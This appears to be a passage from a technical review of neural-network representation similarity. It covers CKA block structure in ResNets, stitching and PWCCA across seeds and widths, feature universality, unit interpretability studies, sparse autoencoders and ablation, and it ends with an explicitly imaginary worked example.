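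Finding the first component exactly at every step would be slow, so they estimated it by power iteration. The program stores a direction u, multiplies it by XᵀX and rescales the result to length 1. Repeating this turns u towards the direction of greatest variance. They ran only one iteration per training step, starting from the previous estimate. They applied the penalty only to ReLU layers from the second stage onwards.

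The penalty eliminated the block structure without reducing accuracy. The table shows test accuracy for some of the networks.

| Training set | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 (1×) | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 (1×) | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 95.7% | 95.9% |
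| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 (1×) | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38 (10×) | 80.5% | 81.1% |

On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the gains were only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points across all five networks tested. They were larger on CIFAR-100 (0.6 to 1.2 points) and on a 3,000-image subset containing 6% of CIFAR-10 (0.7 to 1.4 points). Large networks don't need block structure to be accurate. It is less certain whether block structure harms them, because the penalty could improve accuracy in some other way, and it gave the researchers an extra setting to tune.

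Several other changes to training also weakened the pattern.

| Change | Effect on block structure |
|---|---|
| Randomly dropping colour channels and varying brightness, contrast, saturation and hue | Reduced |
| Shake-Shake regularisation, which gives the network three branches and combines them at random | Eliminated at every network size tested |
| Transfer learning, which starts from pretrained weights | Reduced, but still visible in the largest network |
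| Minibatches of 16 images instead of 128 | Greatly reduced, especially in deep networks |

The effect of colour augmentation fits the evidence on backgrounds, because augmentation makes a particular shade of blue or white a less consistent feature. Minibatch size has no obvious connection to colour, so the choice of images alone doesn't explain when block structure forms.

In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, methods that weakened the first component gave slightly higher accuracy than standard training, though they caution that each method also changes other things. The penalty, transfer learning and Shake-Shake also made networks from different seeds more similar under CKA. Removing the dominant images' influence on the score would produce part of that increase even if the features for most images stayed the same.

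Ni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks with Identity Layers*, penalised similarity between layers by adding the CKA between pairs of layers in the same stage to the training loss. They wanted networks that work well with most of their weights removed. The accuracy of a ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-100 improved modestly, from 70.64% to 71.90% with 85% of its weights removed and from 60.22% to 60.36% with 98% removed.

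These gains don't show that the layers became less redundant. Ni and colleagues generally calculated CKA from only eight images per minibatch, using the ordinary formula. By Murphy and colleagues' approximation, two unrelated layers with 4,096 independent units each would score 0.998 on eight images. Correlations between real units lower this figure, but the penalty may still have worked for reasons other than making the layers less alike.

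### Network, test images or similarity score?

The block structure depends partly on the similarity score. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their analysis with other kernels. The cosine kernel, which compares only the directions of the activation vectors, gives high similarity within the group of dominant images and within the group of other images, but low similarity between the two groups. The radial basis function kernel treats all distant points as about equally dissimilar, so even the dominant images are dissimilar to one another.

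The dominant images affected all these kernels, but linear CKA produced the strongest bright squares. After Nguyen and colleagues removed these images, none of the kernels showed a large block of similar layers, and the differences between their heatmaps mostly disappeared.

The pattern can also disappear without much effect on accuracy, as it did in the wide ResNet-34s that Davari and colleagues retrained to match a narrow network's heatmap. When they trained a small network to have high CKA between all its layers, without specifying how it should do so, a group of images from a single class moved far from the others in the last hidden layer. Nguyen and colleagues found much the same arrangement in large networks.

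Studies using different similarity scores have reached opposite conclusions about whether adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to cause mistakes, makes layers more alike. *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective* (2023) found that it raised the CKA between layers. *Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (2022) used frame CKA, a variant that is more sensitive to small-scale structure in the representation, and found that adversarial training made the layers of an ImageNet ResNet-50 differ more. The studies also trained different networks in different ways, so the choice of score may not be the only reason their results differ.

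The heatmaps also depend on the test images. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 kept their block structure when Nguyen and colleagues tested them on corrupted CIFAR-10 images or on CIFAR-100, but they produced very different heatmaps on tissue images from Patch Camelyon.

Gondhalekar, Hassan and colleagues (2023), in *Towards out-of-distribution generalization in large-scale astronomical surveys*, found that unfamiliar images can also make a block structure appear. Their convolutional networks estimated two properties of the universe from simulated maps instead of classifying images. The researchers scored the estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

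| Maps | R² on the simulation used for training | R² on a different simulation | Heatmap on the different simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas temperature | 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.16 and −10.61 | Clear block structure |
| Total matter | 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.99 and 0.98 | Similar to the original heatmap |

The network's weights stayed the same within each row, so only the test images could have changed the heatmap. Gondhalekar and colleagues suggest that block structure on new data could be a warning sign that a network has failed to generalise. Their evidence is limited to one failure and one success. CIFAR networks with block structure still classify their test images accurately, so block structure alone isn't a reliable sign of failure.

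Still, block structure reflects real behaviour in the network. Certain simple images produce very large activations in one direction, and that direction persists through many layers. Changing how the network trains can remove this behaviour. However, it shows up as a bright square only if the test set contains such images and the similarity score gives them enough weight.

### Later evidence and larger datasets

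Davari and colleagues also saw the bright squares in wide ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, and Ni and colleagues found high similarity between layers in networks trained without their penalty. Neither study repeated the experiments that identified the dominant images, so the evidence that those images cause the pattern comes mainly from the 2022 paper. However, Davari and colleagues' theorem independently explains why a few outliers can have such a large effect on CKA.

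*Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (2025) found a related pattern in LLaMA-2 chat models, whose first principal component stays nearly constant across layers. Unlike in the ResNets, the CKA between layers dropped sharply at some points, and these drops followed changes in the second and third components. A stable first component therefore doesn't always produce one large block of similar layers.

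Nguyen and colleagues made all their block-structure heatmaps from networks trained on 32×32-pixel images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Patch Camelyon. They studied large networks on relatively small datasets partly because medical researchers often have little data, and they say that settings with much larger and more varied datasets need further study. They also trained deep and wide ResNets on ImageNet, but only to compare the networks' errors.

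Doimo's comparison of nearest neighbours, which a few outliers can't dominate, provides some evidence from ImageNet. The 95% overlap between recorded layers in the middle of the ResNet-152 means adjacent layers were very similar for typical images, but small changes can add up. If each step replaced a random 5% of the neighbours, only about 60% of the original neighbours would remain after ten steps. A block structure requires layers far apart to look alike too, so high similarity between adjacent layers isn't enough to establish one.

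## Do separately trained networks learn the same features?

Convolutional networks trained from different seeds share only some of their individual channels, but a simple linear layer can usually connect the lower layers of one to the upper layers of another with little loss of accuracy. Wider networks generally learn more similar representations. CKA scores for very wide networks seem to contradict this, probably because a few dominant images determine the scores. Trading depth for width has a small but systematic effect on which images a network gets wrong.

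### Matching single channels across seeds

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four copies of a slightly modified AlexNet on ImageNet from different random seeds. The networks reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. Within each layer, the researchers correlated the activations of every channel in one network with those of every channel in another over the validation images, then looked for each channel's best match in the other network.

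| Convolutional layer | Channels | Share with no counterpart correlated above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 96 | 17% |
| Second | 256 | 37% |
| Third | 384 | 63% |
| Fourth | 384 | 92% |
| Fifth | 256 | 75% |

The best pairs of channels in each layer matched almost perfectly, so training produces some channels reliably. But most channels in the deeper layers had no close match.

A channel with no match in the other network can still carry a shared feature if the other network spreads that feature over several channels. Suppose one network has m uncorrelated features of equal variance, each in its own channel. Every channel in the other network is an equally weighted sum of all m features, with a different combination of signs. The correlation between any channel in one network and any channel in the other has a magnitude of 1/√m, which is 0.71 for two features and 0.35 for eight. The correlation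 is lower with eight features even though both layers can still hold the same information.

Li and colleagues tested whether a channel in one network corresponds to a mixture of channels in another. They predicted each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 channels predicted a channel almost as well as all 256 did. In the first layer, an average of 4.7 channels gave an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 without the penalty. Small groups of channels in these two layers therefore represent much the same features in both networks, even where single channels differ. For instance, one network might use six channels for faces and the other five, so one channel would have no match.

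Predictions for the third to fifth layers were poor even without the penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether those layers really differed or whether their program had failed to find a good mapping.

### Stitching two seeds together

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, scored each stitched network by its

stitching penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the network that supplies the upper layers.

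In one study, researchers trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The pairs included ResNet-18s at half, normal and double width, a ResNet-164 and a five-layer convolutional network. At every layer where they joined two networks of the same kind, accuracy fell by at most about three percentage points. Networks trained on separate sets of images gave similar results.

The penalty was also low when the early layers came from an untrained network, so successful stitching at those layers is weak evidence about what training produced. Stitching is also easy near the output, so the middle layers provide the best evidence, and they were compatible too.

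Early layers depend less on the labels than later ones do. Bansal and colleagues trained some ResNet-18s only to separate animals from objects, and others with 10% or 50% of the labels randomised. The first half of each network could replace the first half of a standard CIFAR-10 network and work just as well, but this failed when all the labels were random.

Morcos and colleagues found a similar division in 2018 using PWCCA. They trained five networks on the correct CIFAR-10 labels and five on one fixed set of random labels. The early layers were about equally similar across all the networks. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels resembled one another more than those trained on random labels did. The networks trained on random labels differed from one another as much as from those trained on correct labels, although they had all memorised the same random labels.

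### Do wider networks agree more?

Morcos and colleagues also trained groups of five networks at 13 widths, from a quarter of the base width to seven times it. The networks had 11 convolutional layers and trained for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10. The PWCCA distance (1 minus the similarity) between networks trained from different seeds fell substantially as width increased.

Wider layers can get higher similarity scores by chance, so the researchers compared a random 128 channels from the final layer of each network. Those channels made up the entire layer in the narrowest networks but less than 4% of it in the widest. The researchers argue that any remaining bias should make wide networks look less similar, so it would not explain the trend.

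Groups whose networks were more similar to each other also had higher test accuracy, with a correlation of −0.96 between distance and accuracy. Morcos and colleagues suggest that similarity could predict accuracy without a test set. However, increasing the width raised both similarity and accuracy in this experiment, so the correlation doesn't show that similarity predicts accuracy among groups of the same width.

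One proposed explanation is that a larger network is more likely to contain a small subnetwork whose random initial weights suit the task, so wide networks might often converge on the same kind of subnetwork. Another explanation comes from infinite-width theory, in which the randomness of individual channels averages out.

The second explanation also applies before training. The table of image similarities in a very wide untrained layer is an average over many independent random channels, so it is nearly the same for every seed. Wide networks could therefore agree without having learned anything in common. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models had a higher average CKA with random weights (0.864) than after training (0.612). The networks that Morcos and colleagues trained on random labels partly address this problem, since they had the same architecture as the others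 but were less alike in later layers. A full test would need untrained networks at every width.

Stitching can also show whether one representation is better than another. Bansal and colleagues trained ResNet-18s at quarter, normal and double width. Inserting the lower layers of a wider network into a narrower one improved the narrower network's accuracy, while the reverse did not help. Layers from a network trained for 160 epochs improved one trained for 80, and layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000. The weaker networks' upper layers could use these representations with only the stitching layer trained, so the stronger networks had learned better versions of compatible features.

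### Why wide networks can look different under CKA

Nguyen and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In their widest and deepest ResNets, the layers inside the block structure were highly dissimilar between networks trained from different random seeds. Vyas and colleagues, however, found that networks of different widths were more similar the wider they were.

| Study | Comparison | Channels in first layer | Training images | Measure | Result |
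|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | Between seeds | 16 to 448 | Repeated for 100 epochs | PWCCA | Agreement rises with width |
| Bansal and colleagues | Between seeds | 32 to 128 (ResNet-18) | Repeated | Stitching | Compatible at every width tested |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Between seeds | 16 to 160 | Repeated for 300 epochs | Linear CKA | Little agreement inside the block structure |
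| Vyas and colleagues | Between widths | Up to several hundred or more | Mostly fresh | Loss, class scores and image similarities | Agreement rises with width |

Width multipliers can't be compared directly across these studies because the base models differ. The base model of Nguyen and colleagues has 16 channels in its first layer, while those of Morcos and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues have 64. A width of "10×" in the first study can therefore mean fewer channels than "7×" in the others.

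Much of the conflict comes from the choice of similarity measure. Different images dominate the block structure in different seeds, and linear CKA gives those images most of the weight, while PWCCA gives them less. In the earlier example, two layers shared ten components that each held 1% of the variance but did not share the one that held 90%, and CKA was about 0.001. PWCCA weights each component roughly by its standard deviation, provided the components are spread evenly over the units. The large component therefore gets a weight of √0.9 = 0.95 and the ten small ones get 10 × √0.01 = 1 in total, so the score is 1/1.95, or about 0.51. Stitching can ignore the large component completely if the upper layers don't need it.

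Bansal and colleagues cite the seed-specific layers reported by Nguyen and colleagues as a case where networks look more different under CKA than under stitching. They also applied both measures to one pair of ResNet-18s, one trained with labels and the other without. CKA varied from 0.35 to 0.9 across the layers, but the stitching penalty never exceeded three points.

Repeated data can't be the whole explanation, since Morcos and colleagues also trained on the same images many times and still found that agreement rose with width. Repetition may contribute indirectly, though, because block structure appears when a network is large relative to its training set, and a steady supply of new images should make that structure less likely.

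The parametrisation (how weights and learning rates scale with width) matters mainly for comparing networks of different widths, because neural tangent scaling, unlike μP, makes features change less in wider networks. Two networks of the same width have the same scaling, so it can't explain why they learn different features from different seeds.

Averaging over seeds can also hide disagreement. If blue backgrounds dominate half of the networks at each width and white backgrounds dominate the other half, the average table of image similarities could be the same at every width even though two individual networks often have a CKA near zero. Nguyen and colleagues compared individual networks, but some of the evidence from Vyas and colleagues comes from averaging the outputs of several.

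Together, these studies suggest that most of what a network learns depends less on the random seed as the network gets wider, although the largest component in some layers can still differ between runs. This conclusion combines results from different architectures. A direct test would apply CKA, PWCCA and stitching to the same pair of very wide networks, with and without the dominant images.

### Wide networks against deep ones

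Networks of different shapes can also develop similar representations. Nguyen and colleagues compared wide and deep ResNets of similar accuracy. When neither network had a block structure, a layer in one was broadly most similar to the layer at the same relative depth in the other. Layer 7 of a 14-layer network would thus correspond to about layer 31 of a 62-layer network. Layers inside a block structure did not closely match the layers of any other network.

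Nguyen and colleagues found that deep and wide networks made different predictions even when their average accuracies were statistically indistinguishable. They trained 100 ResNet-62 (1×) and 100 ResNet-14 (2×) models on CIFAR-10. The two architectures are also fairly close in size, at about 0.95 million and 0.68 million weights, so this is a cleaner comparison than most between deep and wide networks.

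For each test image, Nguyen and colleagues calculated the share of networks in each group that classified it correctly. With 100 networks per group, these shares would differ somewhat by chance, typically by about seven percentage points if every network had a 50% chance of getting the image right. To account for this, they also compared two separate groups of 100 ResNet-62s. The gaps between the deep and wide groups were substantially larger than those between the two deep groups, so architecture affects which images a network gets wrong.

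Widening or deepening only the third stage of a ResNet-50 produced networks with similar overall accuracy on ImageNet. However, the wide and deep networks had statistically significant differences in accuracy on 419 of the 1,000 classes, while chance alone would produce about 50 such differences at the 5% threshold used.

| Group of ImageNet classes | Wide networks | Deep networks |
|---|---|---|
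| Structures and geological formations (68 classes) | 74.9% | 74.6% |
| Consumer goods (62 classes) | 72.1% | 72.4% |
| Dogs (118 classes) | 81.6% | 81.6% |

Seashores, libraries and bookshops were among the five classes that most favoured width. This is weak evidence that wide networks specialise in scenes and deep ones in objects, because the differences are only 0.3 percentage points and detecting them required averaging many seeds. Class also accounted for just 11% of the variation in accuracy gaps across individual images. Most of the effect of architecture therefore depends on the particular image rather than its class, and Nguyen and colleagues did not identify which hidden features cause it.

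### Equal accuracy with different representations

Two networks that make different predictions must have different outputs, but networks can produce nearly the same outputs from different representations.

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved this for classifiers that calculate

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y)),

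where f(x) is the last hidden representation of image x and g(y) is a vector of weights for class y. Imagine the class vectors arranged in a circle, with each image close to the vector for its class. A second network has the same classes in a different order around the circle, and its images move with their classes. No linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

When the class vectors are short, each network gives some probability to neighbouring classes, so their outputs differ. Lengthening the vectors makes both networks more certain of the correct class, so their outputs differ less. In one simulation, lengthening them from 3 to 18 reduced the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities differ, from 0.887 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations stayed near zero.

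Nielsen and colleagues saw a similar rearrangement in two ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one network, and between cars and horses in the other. The networks had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but the mean canonical correlation between them was only 0.55.

This pair is weaker evidence than the theorem. The divergence between the two networks' outputs was about 1.1, so their predictions differed even though their losses were similar. The last hidden representation also had only two dimensions, so the ten classes had to lie in a plane, where each had only a few neighbours. With nine or more dimensions, complete neural collapse would place all ten classes at equal distances. Any reordering of the classes would then be a rotation or reflection, which a linear map could undo. This mechanism may therefore matter less in ordinary ResNets, whose last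 hidden layers have far more dimensions.

Training history can also leave lasting differences between networks. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small convolutional networks on MNIST from identical initial weights. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, while the other learned 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on all ten digits with the same minibatches.

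Within 10,000 steps of this shared training, both networks in 16 of the 20 pairs reached at least 97% test accuracy, with a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points between them. Yet the average CKA for these pairs across two hidden layers was 0.86, and the paired networks disagreed on 3.1% of test images. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the average CKA was 0.81 and the average accuracy gap was 0.18 percentage points after 50,000 steps, or about 128 passes through the shared training set.

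Despite the difference in CKA, both networks appear to have kept about the same information about the classes. With 500 labelled images per class, the accuracy of linear probes on the two networks differed by only 0.09 percentage points on average. With 25 per class, the gap was about one point, though not statistically significant. Different geometry may therefore make a representation slightly easier or harder to learn from when labels are scarce.

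Mutlu repeated the experiment with upright and rotated digits, so that both early tasks contained the same ten classes. The CKA gap remained. But none of the experiments compared networks trained with the same task order and different minibatches. Small early differences can grow during training, so the gap may not be specific to task order. The networks also had only two convolutional layers, so the results may not carry over to large ResNets.

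### Do larger models converge?

Some researchers expect differences between networks to shrink as models improve. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of the world. They measured agreement by the overlap between each image's nearest neighbours in two networks:

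overlap = (1 / nk) Σᵢ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)|,

where n is the number of images and N_A(i) contains the k nearest neighbours of image i in network A. If two networks share three of an image's ten neighbours, that image contributes 0.3. Unrelated networks would share about 1% of them in a set of 1,000 images.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and grouped them by how well they performed on a set of new tasks. The best models had representations more similar to one another than the weaker models did. One proposed reason is that a larger model can compute more functions, so it is more likely to reach the best representation, if one exists. Another is that few representations work well for many tasks.

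Morcos and colleagues changed only width and the seed, whereas the 78 models also varied in architecture, training data and training objective, so the trend doesn't isolate the effect of size. Training for classification can reduce agreement. Fine-tuning CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, to classify ImageNet images made its image representations less similar to those of language models.

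Whether models converge also depends on how strict the comparison is. Stretching long distances more than short ones can lower CKA while leaving every image's neighbours unchanged. The trend in shared neighbours remains after Gröger and colleagues' correction for chance, but researchers still dispute whether the overall geometry also converges. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi and colleagues show that neighbour overlap becomes a stricter test when researchers add images without raising k, because the nearest neighbours lie closer together.

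How similar two networks appear also depends on the images used to compare them. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2025) compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets and tested whether pairs of models that were relatively similar on one dataset were also relatively similar on another. The training objective strongly influenced this consistency, while architecture and model size did not appear to be major factors. Similarities were more consistent for models trained without labels than for image classifiers, so two classifiers that represent one set of photographs alike may represent another quite differently.

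## What follows for interpreting learned features?

Researchers interpret a feature by stating which property of an image makes part of a network respond, as in "this channel detects dog heads". Such a label may fit one layer, checkpoint or training run but not another, and it may depend on which images the researcher looked at. Even an accurate label doesn't show that the network uses the feature to classify images.

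### Four choices that affect the label

A feature can have its own channel in one layer and none in the next. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, traced a car detector through InceptionV1, an ImageNet network also known as GoogLeNet. In layer mixed4c, one channel detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, several channels that respond mainly to dogs also carry the car signal, and no channel detects only cars. Someone who studied only that layer could label those channels "dog" and miss the car signal.

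The checkpoint also matters, because a label that fits a unit after epoch 1 may be wrong by epoch 100. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) estimated how easily people could tell what each unit of a ResNet-50 responds to, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average was above chance before training. It rose to about 0.93 after the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined over the remaining 99 epochs while accuracy improved. They suggest that the network first learns detectors for colours and simple shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to name.

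The features a network learns can also depend on its random seed. Few fourth-layer channels in Li and colleagues' AlexNets had a close counterpart in a network trained from a different seed, so even a careful description of one such channel may apply to only one training run.

The images that activate a unit most can mislead because features rarely appear alone. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit that responds to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so judging from them alone, the unit could just as well be responding to beaks, claws or blue sky. Looking at images with weaker activations helps. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) divided each feature's activations into ten equal intervals and sampled images from each.

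### Do the same features and circuits recur?

Labels would be more useful if they carried over from one network to another. Olah and colleagues proposed that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks, a claim called universality. They use "feature" to mean a direction in a layer's representation, often a single channel. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them.

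A well-studied example is a family of curve detectors in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. An early curve detector connects to a later one with the same orientation through a 5×5 grid of weights, which are positive in the shape of the curve and slightly negative or zero around it. The later detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve that lie along a longer one. Early detectors for the opposite orientation connect to it with negative weights, so they reduce its response.

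Olah and colleagues support the label "curve detector" with seven kinds of evidence:

- synthetic images optimised to activate the channel
- ImageNet photographs that activate it
- drawn curves of known radius and orientation
- photographs rotated step by step, which activate one detector after another
- the weights leading into the channel
- the later features that use it
- a version of the circuit with weights set by hand, which behaves much like the original.

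The evidence that such features recur is much thinner. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet-50. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, which helps to locate the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Some low-level features also appeared in networks trained on scenes instead of ImageNet. Olah and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal. In *Branch Specialization*, Voss, Goh and colleagues (2021) also report that related features gather in the same branch of a layer in a wide range of vision models.

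One objection is that curves and edges are simple enough for almost any vision model to need them, so their recurrence is weak evidence that detectors for dog heads or cars recur too. Another is that two channels can respond to the same photographs for different reasons. For example, a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies would be highly correlated on ImageNet. To rule this out, researchers would have to find the same features, connected by the same pattern of weights, across several layers of many networks. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they had not done this.

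More recent evidence of similarity between networks doesn't show what single channels respond to. Simon and colleagues count representations shared across models among the signs that a theory of deep learning is emerging, but the theory they describe deals mainly with coarse statistics.

If universality holds in a strong form, researchers could compile a catalogue of visual features and reuse it across models. If it mostly fails, they will have to study each important model separately.

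### Are larger models easier to interpret?

A larger network has more channels, so it could give each feature its own channel. In 2023 Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether this makes single units easier for people to understand. They compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) to ConvNeXt-B (89 million). Some pairs differed mainly in one respect, such as width (ResNet-50 versus WideResNet-50) or training data (1 million ImageNet images versus 400 million captioned images).

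In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images would activate the unit more. The researchers randomly selected 84 units per model, and 30 people judged each unit. They collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed their quality checks.

People chose correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The differences between models were too small to matter in practice, so neither size, width nor extra data helped. ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored slightly lower than the much older GoogLeNet. Synthetic images optimised to activate a unit helped people less than photographs did for every model tested with them.

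The 80% figure also overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of each unit's activations. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two ResNet-50s with less extreme images, and accuracy dropped sharply even at the first step, the 99th percentile. Participants had learned what the most extreme images had in common, which told them little about how the units responded to other images.

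The 2024 study automated the test. For a new image q, a program calculates

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating images − average similarity to the weakly activating ones,

using a measure of image similarity based on human judgments. It then estimates the probability of a correct choice as

p = σ(α[Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)]),

where q⁺ is the image that activates the unit more, q⁻ is the other one, α is a fitted constant and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A unit's score is the average of p over 20 trials. These scores had a correlation of 0.80 with human results for individual units. They also correctly predicted which untested units people would find easy or hard.

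Zimmermann and colleagues applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 models. More accurate classifiers had less interpretable units on average, with a correlation of about −0.5. Wider layers had more interpretable units, although they warn that other factors, such as a layer's depth, could explain this. Other studies don't clearly favor width. WideResNet-50 had no clear advantage in the human test, and Gilboa and Gur-Ari found that synthetic images for single units looked less natural in wide networks.

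A later experiment cast doubt on the test. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating images with ones from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50% by guessing, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They could beat chance by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating ones.

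In the original test, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines reverses their order, with ViT-B/32 about 26 points above its baseline and ResNet-50 23 points above. However, ResNet-50 had less room to improve. It gained 23 of a possible 40 points, while ViT-B/32 gained 26.4 of a possible 46.4, or about 57% for both. The control shows that small differences between models are unreliable, but it doesn't establish that either model is easier to interpret.

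*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reached a different conclusion with its own automated measures. It reports that interpretability differs strongly between common models and is usually lower in vision transformers and in smaller, less accurate convolutional networks. Whether scale helps may therefore depend on how researchers define interpretability.

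### Directions instead of single channels

All these comparisons could be misleading if single channels are the wrong thing to interpret. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs, so researchers call it polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has channels by giving each feature a direction that spans several channels. A layer with n channels can have only n directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly so. If cars and dogs rarely appear together, their features can share channels with little confusion.

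A sparse autoencoder tries to recover these directions. It takes the activations x at one position in an image and computes

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b)) and x̂ = W_d f + b,

where f has more entries than x. Training adjusts the two weight matrices and the offset b to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ.

The first term penalizes errors in reconstructing x. The second pushes most entries of f to zero, so each position activates only a few features. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature.

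Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1. Some of the resulting features were curve detectors for orientations that no single channel covered. Another channel responds to curves in two very different orientations, and the method split it into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. The third feature shrank as Gorton increased the sparsity penalty λ, which suggests that it was partly an artifact of the method. Gorton presents these results as examples and did not systematically test how common they are.

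*Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) extended the work to five later layers, mixed4a to mixed4e. A k-sparse autoencoder keeps only the largest features at each position, here 32, and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. In the branches with 5×5 filters, features tended to progress from animals in particular poses to particular species. This evidence also consists of selected examples.

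Tests with people support interpreting directions rather than single channels. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) tested how well 481 people could interpret features from ResNet-50 and VGG16. They computed the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a layer's activations as sums of a few patterns that contain no negative values. People recognised what a direction's images had in common more reliably than they did for single channels, and the advantage grew in deeper layers. ResNet-50 was more interpretable than VGG16, but only when the researchers compared directions. However, they learned each set of ten directions from the 300 images that most activated one channel, and starting from such similar images may have favoured coherent results.

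The evidence for sparse autoencoders is weaker. In an analysis they describe as exploratory, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) applied their automated score to two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic improvement over the original layer. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) had also proposed a way to search for interpretable directions, using a score they checked against human judgments.

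### Testing whether the network uses a feature

Images that activate a feature show only a correlation, so researchers use ablation to find out whether the network relies on it. To ablate a channel, they usually set its activations to zero. For a direction d of length 1, they can replace each image's position along it with the average:

x′ = x − [(x − x̄) · d] d,

where x̄ is the average activation vector. Everything at right angles to d stays the same.

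Ablation has shown that the most readable units are not always the most important. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, measured how strongly each channel of a ResNet-50 favours one ImageNet class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Here μ_max is the channel's average activation for the class that activates it most strongly on average, and μ_rest is its average activation for all other classes. A channel that averages 0.9 for goldfish and 0.1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.8.

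In the trained network, ablating the most selective channels in the early and middle stages reduced accuracy less than ablating random ones, but in the last stage it reduced accuracy more. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch of training and then fell in all but the last stage, and ablating selective channels generally did more damage during the first epochs than later. When Ranadive and colleagues penalized selectivity from the start of training, the network performed significantly worse, but penalizing it from epoch 5 made little difference. They suggest that many selective channels in a finished network are remnants of an early shortcut.

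Overall accuracy can hide the effect of ablating a unit. Ranadive and colleagues cite 2018 work in which ablating a selective unit lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, so the total barely changed. Researchers should therefore report accuracy for each class. A small effect can also mean that other channels carry the same information. In a ResNet, for instance, a shortcut can carry a feature around an ablation inside a block. A large effect may also mislead if the ablation gives later layers input unlike any they received in training. Comparing the ablation with random changes of the same size helps rule this out.

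### Checking a proposed feature

Suppose an analyst studies a third-stage layer of a ResNet-38 (10×) trained on CIFAR-10. Averaging each of the layer's 640 feature maps gives 640 numbers per image. Direction A, the first principal component, and direction B, from a sparse autoencoder, both seem to represent aeroplanes. The analyst chooses both directions using half of the test images and checks them on the other half, which contains 500 aeroplanes. Each direction's score is the probability that a random aeroplane lies further along it than a random image from another class. All the results below are imaginary.

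| Check | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all images | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Score of the best direction in an untrained network | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Score without the most extreme images | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Untrained score without the same images | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Other seeds with a matching direction | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Fall in aeroplane accuracy after ablation | 0.4 points | 7.6 points |
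| Largest fall from 20 random changes of the same size | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |

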